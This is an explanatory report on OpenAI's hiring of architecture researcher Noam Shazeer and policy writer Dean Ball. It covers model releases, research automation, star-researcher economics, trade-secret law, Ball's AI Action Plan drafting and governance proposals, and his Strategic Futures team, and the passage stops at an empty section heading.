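Shazeer had more time to affect later versions of Astra. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported on 30 September that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra because of security problems. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it was the first model to score 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, using a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and that it scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The numbering suggests that these versions share a base model with the original Astra, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. A lab can make some architectural changes to a finished model with little extra training, such as switching to grouped-query attention. Shazeer could have made such a change to GPT-6.2, but there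 is no evidence that he did.

OpenAI's models also produced a series of mathematical results in these months:

- On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reports a dispute over the credit.
- On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, three of which it withdrew the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).
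- On 26 October it published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). Its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, came out the same day. Fortnow (2026) discusses it in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.
- On 24 November it released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4*).

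These results show how capable the models are, but not who designed them or whether their architecture contributed to that capability. The unreleased model behind the October manuscripts must have been trained by then, so most of the decisions about its structure were probably made before Shazeer arrived or in his first weeks.

The earliest large model that Shazeer could plausibly have shaped is code-named "Doug". Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) told investors in a note on 9 July that OpenAI had overcome its pre-training problems and was working on this much larger model. They quote the note in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis. According to the leak that Wallstreetcn relays, Doug still had to go through pre-training in August and might come out by November. As the new head of architecture, Shazeer could perhaps have argued for changes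 at that stage, although labs normally spend months testing a design on small models before they commit to such a run. OpenAI has not said publicly what became of Doug. A model that Shazeer helped to design from the beginning would more likely appear in 2027.

### How much does architecture still matter?

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. This is one of the strongest recent arguments for hiring people like Shazeer. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing was used to train them.

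*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a lab whose methods are six months ahead of a rival's could train an equally good model with about 40% (1/√6) of the rival's computation. For companies that spend many billions of dollars on chips, even a lead of a few weeks would justify a very large salary.

However, "algorithmic progress" includes better training data, reinforcement learning and ways of adjusting a model's parameters, as well as better architecture. Kaplan's statement supports spending on research in general, but it doesn't show how much of the progress came from architecture. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find out which ideas work.

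Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) argues more specifically that simply making transformers larger brings diminishing returns. Citing work from Google DeepMind, the article argues that a transformer is bad at maintaining an internal state that changes over time. It can look up earlier tokens, but this differs from having a memory it can update, much as rereading the list of moves before every turn of a chess game differs from looking at the board. According to the article, the next generation of models needs a new structure, and OpenAI hired Shazeer to help find it.

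Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, seems less convinced that this matters. He told Stratechery that whether a system stores memories in its parameters, and whether it is "a transformer or something else", are details. He cares more about whether it can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He was surprised by how far models had got by writing notes to themselves and reading them back. Two years earlier, he said, OpenAI would have said that they needed extremely long contexts. If notes are enough, there is less to gain from an architecture with a built-in memory.

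But Brockman was talking about what a system can do, and architecture can also greatly affect how much computation it needs. A model has to process its notes again each time it reads them, and in the same interview he said OpenAI was "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to drop products. If a change in architecture cut the computation per token by 10% without reducing quality, it would free a tenth of the computing used to answer ChatGPT's roughly one billion users. Shazeer's published work is mostly about savings of this kind. They are a safer reason for hiring him than the hope that he will replace the transformer, which many researchers have been trying to do for years.

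### Does automation make a leading researcher less valuable?

OpenAI is trying to automate the work it hired Shazeer to lead. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, it estimated that its agents completed without human help 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

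These tasks are short compared with an architecture research programme, which can take months, and somebody had already decided that they were worth doing, so they are better evidence of how agents would do as assistants than as research heads. The weak result for serving code is relevant because efficient text generation is one of Shazeer's specialities. If agents struggle to write that code, they are probably also some way from working out how to change a model so that it runs faster. But the success rate for tasks of this length doubled in seven months, so the gap could close quickly.

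Whether automation raises or lowers the value of good judgement depends on what limits the research. Suppose a lab has enough chips for 20 large experiments a month and its staff can prepare only 20. It can run them all, so no one has to choose. If agents prepare 200, someone has to select the 20 that the lab will run. If 5% of the ideas are good, a random selection will contain one good idea on average, while a research head whose selections are good 15% of the time will find three. Automation makes judgement more valuable in this example because it gives the lab more ideas but not more chips.

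The example holds only while the agents are worse than the person at choosing ideas. Small experiments can partly replace judgement, since a lab can try all 200 ideas on tiny models and scale up the best. But some ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one, so experience of enormous training runs is useful. Agents may learn to make these judgements too. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 21 months after Shazeer's announcement.

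AI already seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic, a competitor. The independent evaluator METR (2026) estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of help from AI. Brockman expects people to become managers who provide "the vision, the judgment, the feedback" while machines do the coding. For now, automation probably makes a researcher like Shazeer more valuable. If OpenAI meets its target, most of the benefit from hiring him will have to come in the next year or two.

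### What research on other stars suggests

Economists and management researchers have studied what happens when stars change employers or disappear. In *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), Groysberg, Lee and Nanda compared star analysts who moved with those who stayed, using data on about 1,050 ranked analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. These analysts recommend shares to professional investors, and the magazine Institutional Investor polls those investors each year to rank the best analysts.

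Analysts who changed banks did worse immediately, and on average their performance remained lower for at least five years. The decline was largest for people who went to a weaker bank or moved alone. Those who moved between equally strong banks recovered after two years, while those who joined a stronger bank or brought colleagues along had no significant decline. Groysberg and his colleagues concluded that a star's performance depends partly on the employer, including the people who work there, its systems and skills that are useful only there.

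Some of this probably applies to Shazeer. He had spent most of his career since 2000 at Google, where he designed models around the company's own chips and software. OpenAI trained Astra on graphics chips, which have different strengths. He also appears to have moved without a team. But OpenAI's models were ahead of Google's in June, so he is like the analysts who moved to a stronger employer and lost little.

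The comparison has limits. An analyst's rank depends on what clients think, and a bank with a large sales force can bring its analysts to more clients' attention. Nobody ranks architecture researchers each year. A lab may also be content with a new research head who has one very good idea in five otherwise unremarkable years, because it can use that idea in all of its models. We can learn little about such rare successes from an average over many analysts.

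*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) measured how much leading scientists contribute to the work of others by studying 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. Scientists may change jobs because a project is going badly, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. A sudden death is unrelated to how the research is going, so a later change in the collaborators' output is probably a result of the loss. The study compared the dead scientists' co-authors with similar researchers whose star collaborators were still alive, and adjusted publication counts for journal quality.

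The co-authors' output fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. The drop was largest for those who worked on similar topics, and being in the same place mattered much less. They therefore seem to have mainly lost a source of ideas rather than daily help in the laboratory.

Google's loss resembles the one in the study more closely than an academic's move between universities would. When academics move, former colleagues can still read their new papers and often keep collaborating with them. Shazeer went to a competitor that keeps its architectures secret, so his former colleagues at Google lose access to most of his new ideas. The study is less direct evidence about OpenAI, because it measured the effect of losing a star rather than gaining one. If Shazeer's arrival had an equal and opposite effect on, say, 50 researchers who work on related problems, OpenAI would gain the equivalent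 of two and a half to four researchers, on top of his own work. That would be useful, but a company of OpenAI's size could hire four researchers for far less than a star is likely to cost, so the expense makes sense only if Shazeer himself finds something that others would have missed.

A field can also benefit when a dominant figure leaves. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after a star scientist died, outsiders published more in that scientist's field, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Some of Google's researchers may likewise get to test ideas that Shazeer would have turned down.

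### Google after Shazeer

Google lost its other two technical leads on Gemini within seven weeks of Shazeer's announcement. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals left on 5 August to start Discovery Loop with Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat, a company that aims to automate research. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026, Fortune) reports that on the same day Hassabis handed daily management of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, who also took charge of Gemini's development.

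Shazeer's exit may have made it easier for the others to leave. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quotes a post about the August departures in which Peter J. Liu, a former Google researcher, mentioned Shazeer's exit and predicted that more people would leave. According to Constantin's *Google DeepMind shakeup* (2026), the founders of Discovery Loop had the idea only weeks before they announced it, so probably after Shazeer's announcement. But Vinyals wrote in a farewell post that he was leaving because Dean, who had brought him to Google 13 years earlier, had asked him to join the new company.

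The gap at the top of Gemini was smaller than these departures suggest. Five sources told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu had already overseen the models' development for more than a year (Cai, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*).

Google's problems with Gemini also began before Shazeer left. In May its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised the next major model for June. By August it was two months late because in internal tests it still lagged behind competitors in areas such as coding, and Mills reports that the widely expected Gemini 3.5 Pro never came out. Google had developed the model while Shazeer was one of Gemini's leaders, so his departure can hardly have been the main cause of its weaknesses. If anything, the episode shows how little a famous researcher can do in an organisation that works badly. Cai's sources blamed a shortage of computing power,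 disagreements among Gemini's many project leads and slow bureaucracy. Kan and colleagues similarly blamed a slow and timid culture rather than Dean or Shazeer, and criticised Google for selling large numbers of its AI chips to Anthropic. In June, eWeek's *Google AI Talent Losses Raise Stakes for Gemini* had described a threat to confidence in Google's plans but no measurable slowdown of Gemini.

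In August, Kan and colleagues put the odds that Google would reach the frontier again at zero. On 30 September, Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon for a small group of cybersecurity partners and said that it beat GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks. According to Mills, Bloomberg reported that some employees had found the model's performance lacking, and Google called the report inaccurate. Google made Argon generally available on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Two weeks later it released Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu called Google's strongest model (*Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026). On 18 November it released Gemini 4 Neon, a cheaper model that Kavukcuoglu recommended for complex coding and analysis (*Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

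These releases do not show that hiring Shazeer held Google back, if that was the aim. They may even owe something to his work on pre-training. He quite likely influenced Gemini 4, since Hassabis praised its progress in a note to staff seven weeks after Shazeer announced that he was leaving. The same timing makes a large influence on Astra unlikely. Any damage to Google would show up in the models after Gemini 4.

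### What could he take with him?

OpenAI and Google are both based in California, where the law makes it unusually easy to join a competitor. With few exceptions, Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains a person from a lawful profession, trade or business. An employer there generally cannot enforce a promise not to work for a rival, even one limited to a few months.

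One of the exceptions lets an owner who sells a company, or all of a stake in it, make a valid agreement with the buyer not to compete for a time. But Google's 2024 deal with Character.AI was a licence, not a purchase, which probably made it harder to bind Shazeer to such an agreement. The contract is private, so outsiders do not know whether Google tried.

Google's trade secrets are still protected. Under California's version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known, and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. The details of an unreleased Gemini model would normally qualify. The results of failed experiments might also qualify, since knowing that an expensive approach does not work can save a competitor a lot of money. The protection applies whether someone carries the information out on a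 disk or remembers it. Shazeer is free to use his general skill, anything in his published papers and anything that OpenAI works out independently.

The technology industry's best-known trade-secret case is Waymo's lawsuit against Uber. Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless cars, accused its former engineer Anthony Levandowski of downloading about 14,000 files before he left and started a company that Uber bought. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million, and Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. No one has publicly accused Shazeer of anything similar.

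A former employer has much less evidence when the employee took no files. Some American courts have blocked a move because the employee would inevitably use the old employer's secrets in the new job, but a California appeals court rejected that theory in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also does not let a court bar someone from a job merely because of what they know. If Shazeer advises against an experiment at OpenAI because he saw a similar one fail at Google, Google would find it very hard to learn of this, and harder still to prove that he relied on a secret rather than on 20 years of experience.

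## What did Dean Ball do and argue before he joined OpenAI?

Ball has spent most of his career at think tanks and foundations. He worked in the White House from April to August 2025, and published his views on AI both before and after. Outsiders therefore know far more about his views than about what Shazeer has done since June.

### From local government to the White House

Ball graduated from Hamilton College in 2014 with a history degree. According to the biography on his website, he worked on state and local policy at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, until 2018. He then ran the institute's Adam Smith Society until 2020, and later ran the Calvin Coolidge Presidential Foundation and a research programme on state and local government at Stanford's Hoover Institution. He turned to AI as a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre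 at George Mason University.

By 2024 he was writing Hyperdimensional and strongly opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for large AI models and made their developers liable for some harms. OpenAI also opposed the bill, as the Revolving Door Project points out, and the state's governor vetoed it.

In mid-April 2025 Ball became senior adviser on AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president but controls almost no money. He announced his departure on 11 August, less than three weeks after the AI Action Plan came out, and returned to the Foundation for American Innovation, MeriTalk reported. He also became a visiting fellow at the Heritage Foundation, co-taught a course on governing frontier AI at Yale Law School and advised several groups, including the evaluator METR.

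In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), a podcast recorded on his last day at the White House, Ball explained why he was leaving. Carrying out the plan was mostly a management job, and he thought he would do it to a "B plus" standard, which was not good enough for the White House. He also wanted to try out ideas in public, which a member of the president's staff cannot do.

### Was he the "architect" of the AI Action Plan?

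Ball probably wrote most of the text of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), but he neither commissioned it nor had the authority to approve it. Trump ordered the plan in January 2025, almost three months before Ball arrived. Three senior officials signed its introduction: Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP; David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. Ball named these three as its authors in a newsletter post, also titled *America's AI Action Plan*, which he published the day the plan came out. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also named them as its authors. The Next Web nonetheless called Ball "Trump's AI-policy architect" when he joined OpenAI.

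Ball's biography calls him the "primary staff drafter" of the AI Action Plan. Graves and Bodach, who run his think tank, credit him with "co-authorship", and the Revolving Door Project calls him the primary author. Statecraft's interview with Ball, *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, gives the fullest account. In it, he said that he "personally held the pen" for the vast majority of the process. That role carries real power in Washington, because some of the agencies' comments on a draft conflict and the person holding the pen decides between them.

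Ball also designed the process for agencies to approve the text. He sent each agency only the parts that concerned it, which split one review into 20 to 40 smaller ones and made leaks and interference less likely. Other White House offices saw the whole plan about a month before publication. He used AI to simulate the agencies' objections so he could prepare for them.

Ball told Statecraft that in late April, about two weeks after he joined, the draft was already about 75% similar to the final version. He may have written it quickly, since he had done most of the research before entering government, or colleagues may have started it before he arrived. No other drafter seems to have published an account, and the Statecraft interviewer is a friend of Ball's. "Primary staff drafter" fits this evidence better than "architect". The Revolving Door Project also names him as the main author of two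 executive orders that accompanied the plan, one on faster permits for data centres and one on AI exports.

### What did the plan do for a company like OpenAI?

The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Each contains about a dozen objectives, followed by steps that agencies could take with their existing money and legal powers. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted 103 recommendations. By 27 August 2026 the administration had completed a public output for seven, partly carried out 54 and was working on nine. The Wilson Center could not verify any progress on the other 33. Most of the evidence it found was guidance, new programmes and requests for information. It found far less evidence that anyone had built anything or trained workers.

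AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, classes the plan as applying mainly to the government and not to companies. Ball described the plan as a "should" document with no "shalls". It therefore placed no new legal duties on OpenAI, but what agencies did in response could still help or hurt the company.

The plan gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, the job of testing frontier models for national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. CAISI was to work with the developers, and the plan proposed no power to demand a model or delay its release. This arrangement suited OpenAI. The published results did too, because the evaluations that the Wilson Center lists are all of Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3). The Wilson Center could not tell how agencies use the findings.

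The plan encouraged open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, partly because start-ups can use them without depending on the provider of a closed model. OpenAI mainly sells closed models. The plan also proposed a financial market in which start-ups and academics could buy computing power without long contracts. Both ideas would help OpenAI's smaller competitors, though the plan left each developer to decide whether to release its weights. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, saw the plan's support for them as a change from Biden's executive order, which mostly just grouped them with other large models that needed testing before release. The government had not created the computing market by August 2026, but a federal programme had given resources to more than 600 research teams.

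The plan advised agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related money, and to limit the funding if those rules might make it less effective. It also told the federal government not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. The administration went further after Ball left government. An executive order in December 2025 set up a process for identifying state laws to challenge, and in January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force to fight them in court. These steps served OpenAI, which lobbies for federal law to override state AI laws.

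**Data centres.** OpenAI needs enormous computing power, so it had much to gain from the plan's proposals for faster environmental permits, federal land and a stronger electricity grid. Two data-centre projects have entered a federal fast-track process, and the Energy Department has selected four sites. The Wilson Center found no completed data centres or shorter permitting times that it could attribute to the plan. Ball told Statecraft that land was not the main bottleneck and that he disliked the idea of the government as a landlord that could write any conditions it wanted into a lease.

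**Export controls.** The plan recommended stricter enforcement of the limits on selling advanced chips to China, including work on ways to verify chips' locations, and new controls on parts for chipmaking machines. These measures would hold back OpenAI's Chinese competitors, but export controls can also hurt American labs, as they did Anthropic in June 2026. The plan also proposed selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and software, which could bring OpenAI customers. By late August, the Commerce Department had received 78 applications to offer such packages but had not publicly named any winners, and the administration had not made major changes to the Biden-era chip controls.

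The plan's clearest constraint on OpenAI was that government agencies were to buy language models only from developers that keep them free from "top-down ideological bias". Ball wrote in *Be It Enacted*, a newsletter post from later in 2025, that he had helped draft the executive order that turned this into policy. A company that wants federal contracts therefore has to consider what officials regard as neutral.

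Overall, the plan was good for OpenAI, mostly because it required so little of the company. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised its substance and attention to detail but objected that many provisions were too weak to achieve their goals. For OpenAI, that weakness was a drawback in the provisions on electricity and exports, but hardly in those on testing.

### Private regulators under public authority

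Ball published his most detailed proposal in April 2025, just as he was entering government. He was then also a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for private governance of AI. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a market for regulators, an idea he took largely from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. It would work as follows:

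1. A legislature sets up a commission that licenses private bodies with technical expertise and independence from the industry.
2. An AI developer may choose one of these bodies, which sets standards for safety and security and audits the developer every year.
3. A developer that passes is protected from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misuse its models. It loses this protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.
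4. If a private body turns out to be negligent, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified loses the protection.

The last rule is meant to stop companies from choosing the most lenient regulator. Suppose companies A and B both use a lax regulator, and B's model causes a disaster. The commission then revokes the regulator's licence, and A can be sued over misuse of its own models. This risk gives A a reason to choose a stricter regulator from the start.

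Ball defends the legal protection by comparing AI with other basic technologies. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and nobody expects a power company to pay for crimes committed with electricity. AI has an even wider range of uses. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence, and asks whether the seller of the water should be liable for everything that intelligent beings do afterwards. He also thinks courts handle liability cases badly. Judges and juries without expertise would write the first rules, in whatever order cases arrived. Only about half of the money awarded in such cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

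Scholars such as Gabriel Weil, whose work Ball cites, favour liability because it gives developers a reason to take more care. A safe harbour weakens that incentive. It can also leave a victim with nobody to sue, for example if a criminal uses a certified model to empty someone's bank account and then disappears. Ball partly anticipated this by suggesting that the protection could end above a certain level of damage, such as $500 million. But the commission might also be afraid to revoke a private body's licence, its main sanction. If that body certified most of the leading labs, revocation would expose all of them to lawsuits at once, including those that had done nothing wrong.

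Ball changed his mind about part of this within months. In *Be It Enacted*, he wrote that existing liability law, as applied by the courts, would probably work well for at least the next few years. This matters because the legal protection would have been very valuable to OpenAI, and he had stopped treating it as urgent before the company hired him.

### A pause on state AI laws

Ball has argued for federal pre-emption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws, since the early days of his newsletter. He worries that dozens of states will write conflicting or premature rules for a technology that nobody yet understands well. While he was in the White House, Congress considered a much blunter version, a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws, later shortened to five. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. LawAI, a legal research institute, objected that the moratorium would have eliminated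 nearly all state laws aimed at AI without replacing them.

Ball's own draft bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), was narrower and did offer transparency in return. It would bar states for three years from passing new laws that targeted AI developers in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mental health and disclosure. General laws on consumer protection, civil rights and privacy would still apply. Companies would have to publish information about their models, even after the three years ended.

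The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, favoured some first federal steps but considered universal pre-emption probably unnecessary for now. It also thought state experiments with transparency rules could be valuable, but Ball's draft would have stopped states from starting new ones. Ball himself admitted a more basic difficulty, that it is hard to decide what to pre-empt before the country has decided what it wants.

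The debate was active again when OpenAI hired him. On 4 June 2026, two weeks before his announcement, two House members released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026), the draft would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, also for three years. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and that states already did far more for child safety.

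His objection also applies to Ball's draft, which would have blocked new state laws on chatbots and mental health while requiring companies only to publish what they do to protect children. Ball would answer that families can still sue, as they did with Character.AI, the company Shazeer co-founded. He said in *Scaling Laws* that he had considered its product a "ticking time bomb" before those lawsuits. But courts usually act after someone has been harmed, while a state law can require safeguards beforehand.

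### Transparency and catastrophic risk

Ball opposed SB 1047 but still takes catastrophic risk seriously. In *Be It Enacted* he wrote that "modest" government action was justified because there was enough real-world evidence that frontier models could meaningfully help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology. In his private-governance paper he wrote that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, and that they will probably never solve these problems perfectly. In February 2026 he devoted two posts to recursive self-improvement and what policymakers should do about it.

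Ball's draft bill contains two transparency rules. Companies that spend heavily on AI research would have to disclose how they test for severe risks and reduce them. Companies whose chatbots have many users would have to publish a "model specification", a document that sets out how a model should behave and the limits placed on it. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that spends heavily on research and sells nothing, would only have to make the risk disclosures, while Character.AI would probably only have to publish a specification. OpenAI would have to do both, but according to Ball it was then the only company that already published its specification, so the second rule would have burdened its competitors more.

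Ball prefers rules for companies to rules for individual models because models change so quickly. Many proposals require extra checks for models above a threshold, such as a certain amount of computation used in training. In his private-governance paper, Ball estimated that a given capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. A fixed threshold therefore soon applies to small firms far from the frontier. It can also miss advanced models, as happened when labs began to improve reasoning through extra training at the end. Rules for the whole company would cover its internal use of AI and its research practices as well as its products. On this point, Ball was asking for broader oversight of OpenAI than many model-based rules would provide.

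The remedy still looks small compared with the danger. Ball's bill sets no minimum standard, so a company could admit to a weak safety plan and still fully comply. Ball replies that detailed government rules for reducing these risks would probably cause more problems than they solved. That is plausible for technical methods that change every few months, but less so for simple requirements such as an outside audit, which his April paper included for companies that opted in.

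In November 2024, Ball argued that a Trump administration could be a good home for people worried about AI safety, because Republicans respond to big questions about values and human control. He told Statecraft in 2025 that he still felt "great" about that argument.

### Ball's break with the administration over Anthropic

Six months after leaving government, Ball became one of the administration's harshest conservative critics. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department (now the Department of War) threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk. In *Clawed*, an essay the Hoover Institution dates to 2 March 2026, Ball accused Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth of announcing his intention to commit "corporate murder". Ball described the episode as part of the slow death of the American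 republic.

Ball's argument was more careful than this language suggests. He accepted that a private company should not set policy for the military. A manufacturer may reasonably say that its jet is not certified above a certain altitude, but forbidding the air force to fly higher is different. He thought the military should probably refuse terms of the second kind. But the Trump administration had reviewed Anthropic's terms and accepted them in 2025. If it changed its mind, it could cancel the contract and write a purchasing rule against such terms in classified work. By punishing the company, the administration went much further, signaling to every business in the country that it could not refuse the government's terms and walk away. Ball saw this as an attack on private property.

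He also expected it to damage the administration's own plans. Investors would demand higher returns from AI companies that the government might try to destroy, so fewer data centres would be built. Foreign customers would have less reason to trust American AI, and he thought the export programme he had worked on could now be declared "dead on arrival".

The best argument for the Pentagon's side is that elected officials, not a company's executives, should decide how the armed forces fight. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might withdraw Claude during an operation, or that Anthropic's limits would spread to other contractors that built on Claude. These are good reasons to stop buying Claude, as Ball said, but not to stop others from doing business with Anthropic. But his own position has a gap. He warned readers not to assume that democratic control means government control, and he thought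 that passing a law was increasingly unrealistic. If Congress does not act and officials may not impose their terms, the labs would decide a great deal, and voters would have no obvious way to overrule them.

Ball remained just as critical when the government formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In a post quoted in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (Zvi), he warned against describing the move as the government "backing down", because doing so might encourage it to go further. Gizmodo's *'Corporate Murder'* contrasted him with most of Trump's loyal supporters, who had applauded the attack on Anthropic.

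Ball was both an ally and a critic of the White House when OpenAI hired him. He still supported most of what he had drafted there, but he accused the administration of betraying Trump's stated vision of letting AI thrive. He and the administration also disagreed about how fast AI was progressing. Ball wrote in *Clawed* that AI capabilities were growing rapidly, while the administration, by his account, believed that progress had begun to level off around GPT-5 in the summer of 2025.

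## What is the Strategic Futures team, and what has it done?

Strategic Futures is a small policy team at OpenAI that Ball has led since July 2026. In its first five months, the team launched a blog, and Ball gave a lecture that contributed to a public argument between the heads of the largest AI companies. The rest of the team's work is hard to see from outside, partly because it concerns decisions OpenAI makes privately.

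### The mandate

When Ball announced the team in Hyperdimensional, he listed four subjects for it: catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement (AI systems speeding up the research that produces their successors), AI's effect on jobs, and relations between frontier labs, governments (mainly the federal government) and society.

The team works on public policy, including proposals for legislation, and on OpenAI's internal governance, meaning the rules and procedures by which the company decides what to build, test, release or withhold. For recursive self-improvement, a law might require labs to report how much of their research AI has taken over. The safety lab Apollo Research has called for such reports, according to *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An internal rule might specify who has to approve an experiment in which AI agents train their own successor, and who can stop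 it.

Ball expected to work closely with technical staff, lawyers, executives, policy staff from the national-security and global-affairs teams, and the Preparedness team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes how the company handles the test results. Staff measure whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. An internal advisory group reviews the results and the safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide what to do. A board committee oversees their decisions.

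Ball does not describe his team as having a vote or a veto at any of these steps. He had no power to approve the AI Action Plan either, but he shaped it by writing the drafts. He could have similar influence at OpenAI if he drafts its rules, though nobody has said publicly whether he does.

### Why go inside a lab?

Ball joined OpenAI because he expected labs to make some of the most important decisions about governing AI, "almost by necessity". He also thought that AI would need some regulation and would make new kinds of governance possible. He was talking only about his own career when he described the need to "go inside", and did not suggest that outsiders cannot do good policy work.

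There is a good case for the claim about labs. A lab learns what a new model can do months before anyone else and can change its plans the same day, while a law takes months or years. Some of the decisions concern models that the public never sees. Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that leading companies are developing models that some employees consider too powerful ever to release. A company that withholds such a model still has to decide whether its staff may use it, how to protect it from theft and what to tell the government.

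But this only describes who makes the decisions, and it's a poor reason to be comfortable with the result. A lab has a commercial interest in most of these decisions, and voters cannot remove its executives. Better internal governance could make the problem worse in one respect, because a company with good rules of its own can more easily argue that it doesn't need rules from outside. Ball's team has to work on both internal and external rules at once, and he hasn't explained which should take priority if they conflict.

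### How independent is Ball?

Ball kept full control of his newsletter, his posts on X and his book, and wrote that he could publicly disagree with the company and its leaders. The exceptions are lawsuits and confidential plans.

Most employers would insist on these exceptions, but they cover much of what outsiders would most like to hear from him. He is freest to speak about subjects on which his job gives him no special knowledge. If OpenAI cut short the safety tests of an unreleased model, for example, Ball might well know about it, and might have argued against it, but he could probably not write about it until somebody else had made it public.

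The promise also does not mention OpenAI's own website, where Ball has published his main essays as head of the team. These essays carry notes that the views are his and not necessarily the company's, but the notes do not state whether anyone else had a say in the text.

Ball expected few sharp disagreements anyway. He had talked extensively with OpenAI's leaders over the years and took the job because he thought they shared many of his objectives and values. He also wrote that he had always matched his tone to his position and would have to find the right tone for this role. If he criticises AI companies less than he used to, readers can't easily tell whether he has changed his mind, is being polite or is protecting his employer.

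The record so far does not settle how independent Ball is. In July, in his first weeks at the company, he was involved in a public dispute over remarks about the Chinese model Kimi and open-weight models. The dispute is a weak test of his independence, because OpenAI competes with Kimi and mainly sells closed models, so harsh views of Kimi or open-weight models would have suited the company anyway. A public objection by Ball to something OpenAI itself had done would be better evidence, but no clear case had surfaced by early December. Kwon, to whom Ball reports, told Axios in June that he wanted Ball to "pressure-test and shape our thinking", and Ball may be doing that in meetings. Five months is also a short time. Still, Ball's harshest criticism of the Trump administration came six months after he left it, and he may find it equally hard to criticize OpenAI while he works there.

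### What has the team published?

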